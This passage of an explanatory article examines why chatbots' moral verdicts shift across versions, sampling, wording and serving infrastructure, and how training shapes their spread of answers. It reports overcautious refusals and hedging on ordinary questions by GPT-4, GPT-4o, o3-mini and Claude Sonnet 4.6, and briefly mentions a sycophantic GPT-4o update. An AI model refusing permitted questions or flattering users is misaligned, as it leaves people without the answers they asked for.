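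A short calculation shows what the gap between 27 percent and these baselines means. Suppose the old version answers "yes" to a question with probability p and the new one with probability q. One run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two versions' own reversal rates leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess disagreement therefore depends only on how far the probability has moved. With more than two options, it is half the sum of the squared differences. For GPT-3.5 the excess is about 22 percentage points. If the update completely reversed some answers and left the rest alone, it reversed about 330 of the 1,506 questions' answers. If it only shifted probabilities partway, it must have affected more questions, since a move from 0.3 to 0.7 adds only 16 points of disagreement.

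GPT-4 instead began declining most of the poll questions. Its March version answered 97.6 percent of them and its June version only 22.1 percent. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the March version gave an opinion, while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. Many of the poll questions concern politics more than morals, but ChatGPT changed in the same way when it stopped taking sides on the trolley problem.

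Many individual answers can change with little effect on the average. On a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between the two versions, yet 27.9 percent of its answers changed. On a moral test, two versions could likewise rate the same proportion of acts as acceptable but differ on which ones.

A change in format can also look like a change of verdict. When Chen and colleagues asked whether a number was prime, the March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason to an answer, which was sometimes "Yes". The June version reasoned before answering. If both versions concluded "Yes", a program that takes the first word as the verdict would still record a reversal.

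### Newer models

In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave the Defining Issues Test, a psychological questionnaire, to two pairs of successive chatbots in the last week of August 2025. The test presents five dilemmas, such as whether a father may steal food for his starving family. For each dilemma, the respondent chooses an action, rates the importance of 12 considerations and ranks the top four. The main score measures how much the ranking favours considerations such as fair procedures and moral ideals over self-interest or existing rules. Each chatbot took the test ten times.

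| Chatbot | Average main score | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 63.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.1 | 57.6 | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 59.4 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 63.8 | 1.3 |

Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4, while ChatGPT 5 scored higher than its predecessor. Both differences are statistically significant, and Claude's drop is about four times the variation between runs. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments lowered Claude's score and that a better architecture and more training data raised ChatGPT's, but they did not test these explanations.

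Despite these changes, the chatbots fell into the same category in all 40 runs, with a clear preference for principled considerations. The scores describe which considerations a chatbot ranked highest, and the paper doesn't report how often the chatbots changed their answers about what the father should do.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tests more recent models and measures something closer to a verdict. Huang had models rate how acceptable two actions were in each of 20 established dilemmas, one that followed a moral rule and one that broke it for the greater good. Subtracting the rating for following the rule from the rating for breaking it gives a score between −1 and +1, where a positive score favours breaking the rule. Each score is an average over 24 ways of asking, so a difference between model versions is less likely to come from one unlucky wording.

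| Dilemma | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, second setting | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (harm by omission) | +0.34 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Lifeboat | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.08 |
| Operations | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.53 |
| Robin Hood | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.81 | −0.80 |

The two columns for Sonnet 4.6 are a rough baseline. In the second setting the model could reason before answering, but it wrote no reasoning on these questions, so the columns are close to a simple repetition. They differ by at most 0.04. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the score for the Medicine dilemma changed by 0.56 and crossed the midpoint of the scale. All three versions scored firmly against breaking the rule in the Robin Hood dilemma. New versions therefore don't seem to change every moral judgment, and in these examples the judgments that crossed the midpoint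 were those already near it.

The wording of a prompt can determine which of two model versions looks more willing to sacrifice someone. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, endorsed pushing a stranger off a bridge in 40.1 percent of runs. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their experiment with its closest successor, o3-mini, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. o3-mini endorsed pushing in 3.4 percent of runs and refused to answer in 88.5 percent, while o1-mini had refused in 33.1 percent. But that prompt only named the dilemma. When Himmelreich described the scene instead, o3-mini never refused and endorsed pushing in 71 percent of runs.

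### One snapshot on two days in March

Himmelreich also tested GPT-4o, using the same snapshot as the earlier study. In the prompt, Himmelreich mentioned the trolley problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested only a yes or no and the number of people who would die. There was no system prompt, and the temperature was the default of 1. Himmelreich ran the prompt 1,000 times on 5 March 2026. Nine days later, another 100 runs served as the baseline for a test of different wordings.

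| Answer | Earlier study, late 2024 | 5 March 2026 | 14 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 30.3% | 14% |
| No | 30.7% | 20.7% | 17% |
| Unclear | 26.1% | 35.3% | 48% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 13.7% | 21% |
| Number of runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A two-proportion test shows whether sampling alone could plausibly explain the fall in "yes" answers from 30.3 to 14 percent. If the probability of "yes" was the same on both days, the best estimate of it comes from pooling the runs:

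pooled share = (303 + 14) / 1,100 ≈ 0.288

standard error = √[0.288 × 0.712 × (1/1,000 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.0475

z = (0.303 − 0.140) / 0.0475 ≈ 3.4

If the probability had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 times in 10,000. The difference between the earlier study and 5 March would be even rarer, with a z of about 5.2.

Himmelreich tested four models on two dilemmas on both days, so there were eight chances to find a surprising difference. Even allowing for that, the probability of a result this extreme occurring by chance is only about half a percent. In the other seven combinations of model and dilemma, the "yes" rate moved by about 5 percentage points or less, and none of those shifts is statistically significant. Whatever changed seems to have affected GPT-4o's answers to the trolley prompt in particular.

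### Fewer answers rather than different ones

"Yes" answers fell mostly because GPT-4o gave fewer clear answers of either kind. It answered yes or no in 51 percent of runs on 5 March and 31 percent on 14 March (z = 3.8). Among the clear answers, "yes" made up 59 percent on the first day and 45 percent on the second. That difference could easily be chance (z is about 1.6), since only 31 of the later runs gave a clear answer.

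If the balance between "yes" and "no" had stayed at 59 to 41, the drop in clear answers would still have reduced "yes" from 30 percent of all runs to about 18 percent, which accounts for roughly 12 of the 16 percentage points by which "yes" fell. The comparison with the earlier study is even clearer, because "yes" made up 57 percent of the clear answers then and 59 percent on 5 March. These data are not good evidence that GPT-4o's position on the trolley problem changed.

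Direct contradictions became rarer. The chance that one of two runs gives "yes" and the other "no" is 2 × 0.303 × 0.207, or about 13 percent, for the first session and about 5 percent for the second.

Many of the unclear answers began by apologising for not giving a simple answer and then described what would happen if the user pulled the lever or left it alone. Others asked which version of the scenario the user meant. Himmelreich sorted the answers with a program and also tried a stricter rule that counted any reply containing refusal language as a refusal. For 5 March, the stricter rule raised refusals from 13.7 to 43.6 percent and cut unclear answers to 5.4 percent, but it didn't change the "yes" and "no" counts. The fall in clear answers therefore doesn't depend on how one separates hedging from refusing.

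The second day's wording experiment shows how much GPT-4o's hesitation depended on this particular prompt. GPT-4o answered "yes" in all 100 runs when the prompt described the runaway trolley instead of naming the problem, and in 99 runs when the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" left the share of "yes" answers at 14 percent. Himmelreich concludes that asking for personal advice without describing the scene triggers refusals, and that such refusals are not evidence of a moral position.

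For a single user, random sampling mattered more than the change between the two days. Two answers from the same day fell into different categories of the table about 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent for one answer from each day. A user who got a "yes" on 5 March and a refusal on 14 March could easily have seen the same difference by asking twice on the same day.

### Why the cause remains unknown

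OpenAI's API returned the same snapshot name on both days, and OpenAI says snapshots keep their behaviour consistent. Himmelreich suggests the company may have changed its safety filters or some other part of the serving layer.

A safety filter alone doesn't explain the data well. A filter that blocks answers would normally produce short refusals, but those rose by about 7 percentage points, while unclear answers rose by about 13. Most of the unclear answers discuss the dilemma, so the model itself presumably wrote them. A filter covering all of OpenAI's models should also have affected o3-mini, but its refusal rate on the bridge dilemma barely changed. A change in hidden instructions or in the numerical calculation could alter what the model writes, but the data can't show whether OpenAI made either change. Ordinary rounding differences are an unlikely cause because they should mostly cancel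 out over hundreds of runs, unless new hardware or a new number format shifted the scores consistently in one direction.

Himmelreich did not save the system fingerprint that OpenAI's API can return with each response, and recommends that future researchers save it. A different fingerprint on 14 March would have been evidence of a change at OpenAI, though not of what changed, while an identical one would have made a deliberate change less likely.

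The two-proportion test also assumes that runs are independent, but runs in one session may share a server, a software build or a level of traffic. If GPT-4o's answers normally vary between sessions, the difference between 5 and 14 March might be ordinary fluctuation rather than a lasting change. Each day had only one session for this prompt, so the size of such fluctuations is unknown.

The "yes" rate was very steady in the first session, which seems to support a real change. Himmelreich divided the session into four quarters of 250 runs, and each had 75 or 76 "yes" answers (30.0 to 30.4 percent). Independent draws would usually produce quarters that differ by a dozen or more, and would produce quarters this even less than once in 500 sessions. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the draws were independent.

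Running the prompt in several sessions a day over several weeks would show whether the rate normally fluctuates. Researchers would need to do this before January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots.

### Claude and GPT models over several weeks

Huang asked three models many identically worded questions about moral dilemmas on two occasions, because two versions of a test shared some prompts. The test separated a model's moral position from its habits in answering yes-or-no questions. The models ran at temperature 1 without intermediate reasoning.

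| Model | Time between answers | Pairs of usable answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 2 weeks | 5,125 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 3 days | 126 | 82.5% |

For the two Claude models, these figures set a low upper limit on the average change in verdicts. Disagreement between the two dates is the sum of sampling variation and the squared change in the answer probabilities. If the total is 2.5 percent, the squared change can average at most 2.5 percent across the questions. The answers to a few questions might still have changed a great deal.

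GPT-5.6 Luna's lower agreement is not good evidence of drift. Its answers agreed no more often three days apart than two weeks apart, and its average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on the scale from −1 to +1. Random sampling would explain both results if Luna's answers vary more from one run to the next. A model that gives a minority answer 8 percent of the time on every question would give conflicting answers about as often as Luna did, even if the model had not changed. Confirming this explanation would require pairs of answers from the same day, like the ones Chen and colleagues collected.

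The agreement figures also leave out any pair in which one answer was unusable, for example because the model refused, so they could fail to show a change like GPT-4o's from clear answers to evasive ones. Huang did check refusals separately for two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every prompt about two veterinary dilemmas in both collections, and GPT-5.6 Luna refused no prompts in either.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less stable. Over seven weeks under the same identifier, a measure of how strongly the model favoured the option printed first fell by 0.091. The model also began refusing the two veterinary dilemmas, which it had previously answered. The amount of reasoning it chose to do before answering was the least stable feature. Huang therefore warns that comparisons between Sonnet 4.6's maximum-effort and lower-effort answers partly reflect the date, because the maximum-effort answers came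 about two weeks later.

The new refusals depended on the request settings as well as the date. Over the same few days in late July 2026, Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating prompts about the veterinary dilemmas in each of two settings, but answered all 480 when Huang gave it a fixed reasoning budget. A researcher who tried only one setting might have concluded that the model always or never refused these dilemmas.

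According to Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot whose weights and configuration stay the same. If so, the change came from the surrounding infrastructure, such as a safety classifier or the way the service handles reasoning. Huang accessed Haiku 4.5 through the kind of short name that Anthropic treats as an alias, yet the model's answers hardly changed, so the type of name did not predict which model would behave consistently.

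### When the tester's software changes the answers

A researcher can also make a model's answers appear to drift by changing how the questions reach it. Huang collected some earlier answers through command-line programs for developers, which add their own text to each question. Anthropic's program added a constant amount, about 115 tokens, and OpenAI's added about 1,072 tokens describing the tools the model could use.

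The added text shifted Gemini 3 Flash's scores by an average of 0.335, on the scale from −1 to +1, between a command-line program and Google's API. That is more than most of the differences between Claude versions in the table above. For a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same kind of comparison gave an average difference of only 0.055. A team that tested Gemini 3 Flash through the program in June and through the API in August could mistake the difference for the effect of an update by Google.

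The extra text can also hide part of a real change. Sonnet 4.6's preference for the first option was 0.057 lower in later answers from the API than in early answers collected through a program. When Huang repeated the questions through the program, the preference had fallen by 0.091 over time. The remaining difference of +0.034 might be due to the switch to the API, but it is uncertain because it rests on 11 matched groups of prompts and its confidence interval includes zero. Comparisons between two dates should at least use the same program and settings.

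### How outsiders can detect silent changes

A tester who wants to catch unannounced changes can save a fixed set of prompts, run them at regular intervals and compare the answers statistically. For one prompt with a yes-or-no answer, the two-proportion test is enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the probability of "yes" from p to q, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the tester needs about

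n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs on each date. Detecting a fall from 30 to 14 percent takes about 100 runs each time. A fall from 30 to 25 percent takes about 1,250.

For a whole set of prompts, the tester can use a *permutation test*:

- For each prompt, calculate the share of each answer on the two dates, square the differences and add them up over all the prompts.
- Pool each prompt's answers, randomly reassign them to the two dates and calculate the total again.
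- Repeat the reassignment several thousand times and count how often the shuffled total is at least as large as the real one.

If this almost never happens, sampling probably doesn't explain the difference. The same method works on whole texts if the tester replaces the squared differences with a measure of text similarity. But that version also detects changes in tone or length, so a tester interested in moral verdicts should compare those separately.

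To allow for fluctuations between sessions, the tester has to shuffle whole sessions instead of single answers. With five sessions before a suspected change and five after, there are 252 ways to divide the ten sessions, which is enough for a meaningful test. The GPT-4o comparison has only one session on each side, so there are just two ways to divide them, too few to support any conclusion.

### Token probabilities and near-ties

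Tracking token probabilities takes far fewer requests than sampling answers. A hundred sampled answers can estimate a probability of 0.30 only to within about plus or minus 9 percentage points. If the API returns the probability, a single request gives it to within small rounding differences on the server. The tester can record the probability several times a day for a week to learn its normal range, then look for values outside it.

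However, OpenAI withholds these probabilities for some models. The method also works best when the verdict is the first word, because after a page of reasoning, a large change in the verdict's probability may only reflect which reasoning the model happened to sample.

Testers without access to a model's token probabilities can choose prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. They can find these prompts by asking many short questions repeatedly and keeping those with evenly divided answers. The topic doesn't matter, so a request to pick one of two colours can work as well as a moral dilemma.

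As with rounding, a shift in the model's scores has the greatest effect on near-ties. Suppose an update changes the gap between two tokens' scores by 0.5. If the tokens were tied, their probabilities change from 50–50 to about 62–38, which the tester can detect with about 250 answers on each date. If one token had a probability of 0.99, it drops only to about 0.984, and detecting that takes about 5,000 answers on each date.

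Lowering the temperature makes the test even more sensitive. At a temperature of 0.1, the same shift of 0.5 has the effect of a shift of 5, which moves a tied token from 50 percent to more than 99 percent, so a handful of answers will usually reveal it. But rounding differences caused by other users' requests can also change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied, so a tester has to run the prompts at both busy and quiet times before treating a changed answer as a sign of an update. Many current models also reject or ignore temperature settings, so testers have to sample more answers at the default temperature instead.

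A prompt that splits a model's answers almost evenly can show that something in the system has changed, but not what changed or whether it affects moral advice. GPT-4o's trolley prompt happened to have some of this sensitivity because its answers were spread over four categories. Most of Himmelreich's other prompts got nearly unanimous answers, so they would have been slower to reveal a change. A tester could use near-tied prompts as a quick daily check and run a larger set of moral questions only when they show a change.

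### From a suspected change to a confirmed one

Routine monitoring produces many false alarms. Someone who tests 20 models every week at the 5 percent level makes 1,040 comparisons a year and should expect about 52 significant results even if no model changes. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more of the small changes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 percent, the tester would have to ignore results with a p-value above about 5 in 100,000. The GPT-4o result, at 6 in 10,000, would not meet that threshold, though it would be much less surprising among a thousand comparisons than it was among Himmelreich's eight.

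The next step is to repeat the test, since a false alarm seldom recurs in fresh data. If the difference persists over several sessions, the tester has good evidence that the service's answers have changed, but still doesn't know why.

Finding the cause is easier for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. When several companies offer the same open model, a tester can run the published weights on a separate machine and compare the answers with theirs. If one company's service gives different answers under the same settings, the company may have stored the weights with fewer digits, added hidden instructions or made a software error. The published weights remain a fixed reference as long as someone keeps a copy.

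Outsiders have no such reference for proprietary models. They know about the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, and the bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 that year, because the companies reported them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what happened to GPT-4o's answers between 5 and 14 March 2026, and the study reports no explanation from the company.

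## How human moral disagreement reaches a model's answers

Sampling and rounding can turn a close split between two verdicts into opposite answers, but how close the split is depends on training. A model may give "yes" a probability of 0.6 on one dilemma and 0.99 on another because of what it learned, first from a very large collection of mostly human writing and then from examples and ratings of good answers. People disagree in both kinds of data, and their disagreement affects the model very differently in the two kinds of training.

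### From frequencies to probabilities

In the first stage, pre-training, the software takes a passage from the collection and has the model calculate probabilities for the next token. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually comes next, so the loss is smaller when that probability is higher. The software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with more text.

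Suppose the collection contains 100 comparable passages about breaking a promise to a dying friend. Sixty go on to call it right and 40 call it wrong. If the model gives "right" a probability of q and "wrong" the remainder, its average loss is

L(q) = −[0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)]

| Probability of "right" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
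| 0.99 | 1.848 |

Raising q above 0.60 reduces the loss on the 60 passages by less than it adds on the other 40. At the minimum the two effects balance, so 0.6 / q = 0.4 / (1 − q), which gives q = 0.60. The same holds for any number of possible answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) points out that this kind of loss (cross-entropy) is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution in the data.

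A model that reached this minimum and sampled at a temperature of 1 would have a reversal rate of 48 percent, which is also how often two authors drawn at random from the same pool of writing would contradict each other.

The loss depends only on the counts. It would be the same whether 60 authors were certain that breaking the promise is right and 40 were certain that it is wrong, or all 100 were undecided and happened to split 60 to 40. A verdict probability of 0.60 therefore can't show whether the authors firmly disagreed or were undecided.

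The example also simplifies what "comparable" means, because a moral question rarely appears 100 times in the same words. The model has to generalise from passages that resemble the prompt. Suppose half of the 100 passages come from a forum where 90 percent of writers endorse breaking the promise, and half from one where 30 percent do. The overall share is still 60 percent, but if a prompt is written in the style of the first forum, the model's probability of endorsing breaking the promise should be closer to 0.90. Rewording a question can therefore change which group of writers the answer resembles, even if the meaning stays the same.

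### Why the frequencies are not a survey of opinion

A survey tries to count each person once, but a model's training data includes more text from people who write more and none from people who write nothing. If 600 people approve of an act and write one comment each, and 400 disapprove and write three each, 60 percent of the people approve, but only a third of the comments are approving.

Geography probably affects models' answers too. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western nations and underestimated those of people elsewhere. Pretraining on too little non-Western writing could produce this pattern, although later training could also contribute.

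Copying also affects how often each view appears in the training text. If 50 websites reprint one essay against euthanasia, the model may be trained on the same argument 50 times unless the developer removes the duplicates. Filtering can shift the balance too. A filter that removes abusive text will remove more of one side's writing if that side is ruder, even if the filter doesn't screen for moral views. Outsiders can't measure these effects for a proprietary model because they don't have its training text.

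People also write more about some moral questions than others, and they tend to frame the same question in similar ways. Few people bother to argue that stealing from a toddler is wrong. Someone who asks strangers whether it is wrong to skip a sister's wedding has usually already skipped it or wants to, and tells the story from that side. Readers who reply are judging the kind of story people choose to post, and they might answer differently if asked about missing weddings in general.

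Forum stories seem easy for a model to recognise. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, had GPT-4o mini retell 22,451 posts from the Reddit forum that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, leaving out the forum's slang and format. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling came from that forum. It answered yes at least once for 92.8 percent of them. This suggests that telling a personal conflict in the usual way can be enough to connect a question to one community's writing, though it doesn't show how often the model would wrongly attribute other stories to the forum.

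Some effects of phrasing don't come from differences in human opinion. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", a difference unlikely to affect anyone's moral views.

### What rewards do to a 60–40 split

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data. Post-training usually has two stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* uses the same loss on a much smaller set of example answers, so it pulls the model towards the proportions in those examples. *Preference optimisation* then uses people's choices between pairs of answers to train the model to score highly rather than to match proportions.

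In a common version, the software tries to maximise

average reward − β × D(new, old)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets how heavily the software penalises that movement. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, explain that the penalty keeps the model from deviating too much from where it started.

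At the best possible trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires the reward minus β × ln(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives "right" a probability of 0.60 and "wrong" 0.40, the reward for "right" is higher by 0.5, and β is 0.1. The starting odds of "right" are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The reward difference multiplies them by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148, which raises them to about 223 to 1. The probability of "right" rises to about 99.6 percent, and the reversal rate falls from 48 percent to less than 1 percent.

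If the reward favours "wrong" by the same amount, "wrong" ends up at about 99.0 percent. With a small β, the outcome depends almost entirely on which verdict the reward favours, while a larger β preserves more of the original split.

| β | "Right" if the reward favours it | "Wrong" if the reward favours it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% |
| 1 | 71% | 52% |
| 5 | 62% | 42% |

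The reward itself may come from people who disagree. Developers often fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

A gap of 0.5 then means that about 62 percent of raters prefer "right". In the example, a 60–40 split among writers and a 62–38 split among raters produce a model that says "right" more than 99 percent of the time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training treats a modest majority preference as a score to maximise under a weak penalty.

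This idealised case assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that only two answers exist, and that the reward depends only on the verdict. Real training stops earlier and scores whole texts, so a rater may prefer the "wrong" answer because it is kinder or better organised. If raters care about tone but not the verdict, the reward gap between verdicts is close to zero, and the formula leaves the split almost unchanged.

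A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests how much a verdict can depend on something other than how often each view appears in the training text. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) that GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5 percent of the time in the trolley experiment, while o1-mini did so 99.2 percent of the time. The two models probably learned from much of the same writing. But o1-mini also reasons before it answers, so rewards alone can't explain the difference.

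### Which stage sets the values a model expresses

Bhatia and colleagues followed open models through post-training to find out when their stances changed. They started with four base models (models that had only been through pre-training) of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions five times each at a temperature of 0.7. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

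Supervised fine-tuning changed models' stances early and sometimes by a large amount. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked within the first 9 percent of training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

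The difference matches the training data, in which about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to avoid taking sides. The models trained on WildChat therefore picked up another company's earlier decisions about how a chatbot should answer. Human disagreement about immigration may have contributed to those decisions, but it reached the new models as a tendency to stay neutral rather than as a mixture of opposing verdicts.

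Preference optimisation with two widely used datasets had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe it as minimal to none, which slightly understates some of their figures. Support on climate change rose by 0.27 with one method, SimPO, and by 0.20 with another, PPO. Most of the other changes they list were around 0.1 or smaller. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so training did little to reward a change of stance.

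To test that explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained models to prefer one side consistently. Training the smaller Llama model to prefer pro-immigration answers raised its support for immigration by 0.53 with DPO, which learns directly from the pairs without a separate reward model. SimPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, raised support by 0.15, while PPO, which has that penalty, left it unchanged. Under PPO, a large penalty weight β kept the model near its starting point and a small one allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts.

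Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's verdicts substantially, but only if the ratings distinguish between verdicts and the method allows the model to change. The results come from small models and public datasets. Bhatia and colleagues mention a later blog post that found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, but the large companies don't publish the data needed to analyse moral stances in the same way. The study also averaged stances over many questions, so its figures, like the pooled answers to driving dilemmas, don't show how often a model reverses its answer to any one question.

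### A bias that the tuned model had and the base model lacked

Post-training can also add patterns that people don't share. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with samples of 285 to 491 people. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

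If someone is on an important call and their roommate has a serious problem, a model with a bias toward "no" gives that answer to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers to such opposite phrasings differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7.

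The models clearly preferred inaction when choosing between self-interest and the common good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version tuned for chat showed both biases strongly. The base version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that the biases did not come directly from the human writing in pre-training, at least in this family of models. Fine-tuning doesn't always produce them either, since Centaur was also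 fine-tuned.

The comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimisation, because the chat version had been through the company's whole training process. Maier's explanation is that the company's and users' judgments of what makes a good chatbot answer were a poor guide to consistency. That is plausible, because a rater who reads one answer at a time can't notice that the model would also say "no" to the opposite question.

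A strong tendency to answer "no" makes a model more consistent when someone repeats a question word for word, but it also makes the model contradict itself across equivalent wordings of the question. Repeating only one wording will not reveal these contradictions.

### How the spread of answers compares with people's

*Distributional alignment* is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of answers among people. For a yes-or-no verdict, Russo and colleagues measure it as the difference between two proportions:

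gap = |share of people who find the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

One study used 1,618 retold Reddit stories that GPT-4o mini had never traced to the forum, along with 51,776 verdicts from commenters. Each model ran once for every human verdict on a story, so a story with 32 human verdicts also got 32 verdicts from each model. The models also had to explain each verdict.

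| Source of answers | Average gap at temperature 0 | Average gap at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Random choice among ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Sampling at the higher temperature brought every model closer to the commenters, but a considerable gap remained. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender brought it no closer than the standard prompt did with the best OpenAI models. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model came slightly closer than using any single model, probably because firm but opposite verdicts from different models partly cancelled out.

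The gap was small when at least 90 percent of commenters agreed and grew as agreement fell. On the most divided stories, it reached about 0.34 for the OpenAI models, which often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". If people were split evenly on these stories, an average gap of 0.34 would mean that two runs of a model disagreed at most about 27 percent of the time, while two commenters would disagree 50 percent of the time.

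Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 on a story where 95 percent of people agree and 0.45 where 55 percent do. The growing gap therefore shows only that models' answers are more concentrated than people's, not that models misjudge difficult cases in some special way. Chance also inflates the figures. With 32 answers on each side, even a model whose probabilities exactly matched people's would show an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly divided story.

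The models' explanations also concentrated on fewer values than people's did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned into 60 groups, such as honesty and care. The ten most common made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, four times its share among people.

The researchers could widen the spread of the model's verdicts without training it. Before each run, they drew a few values at random, in proportions taken from people's comments on similar topics, and told the model to judge by them. This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided stories. A gap of 0.05 is about half of what chance should leave with 32 answers on each side, so it needs an explanation, such as many more comments on those stories. The values also came from the same dataset used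 for the test. Still, the result suggests that models can produce a wider range of verdicts than usual if the input varies suitably.

Results on driving dilemmas are more favourable. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) compared 52 models with people and found that proprietary models and open models above 10 billion parameters were relatively close to human preferences, for example in saving more lives and in putting humans before animals. But a model that shares people's general preferences can still give far more uniform answers to a particular case than people do.

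### Indecision about kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers were more uniform than people's. The study gave nine models 14 choices between two kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and repeated each choice 60 times per model at a temperature of 1. On average, 17.3 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent for the eight models with reported figures.

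Some models may have been so consistent because they applied something close to a fixed rule. In a related test with eight types of patient, two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always preferred the lighter drinker. People also prioritized age, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Weighing several considerations leads to close calls, but deciding on one characteristic first can do so only when the patients are equal on it.

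Dickerson and colleagues also offered the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the choices, but the models rarely used it. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

This doesn't hold for all models or all choices about kidneys. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, who also worked on this study, later ran another. The newer models in it usually chose at random where most people picked a patient, although the patients in the two studies differed in other ways. In both studies, the models gave much more uniform answers than people did.

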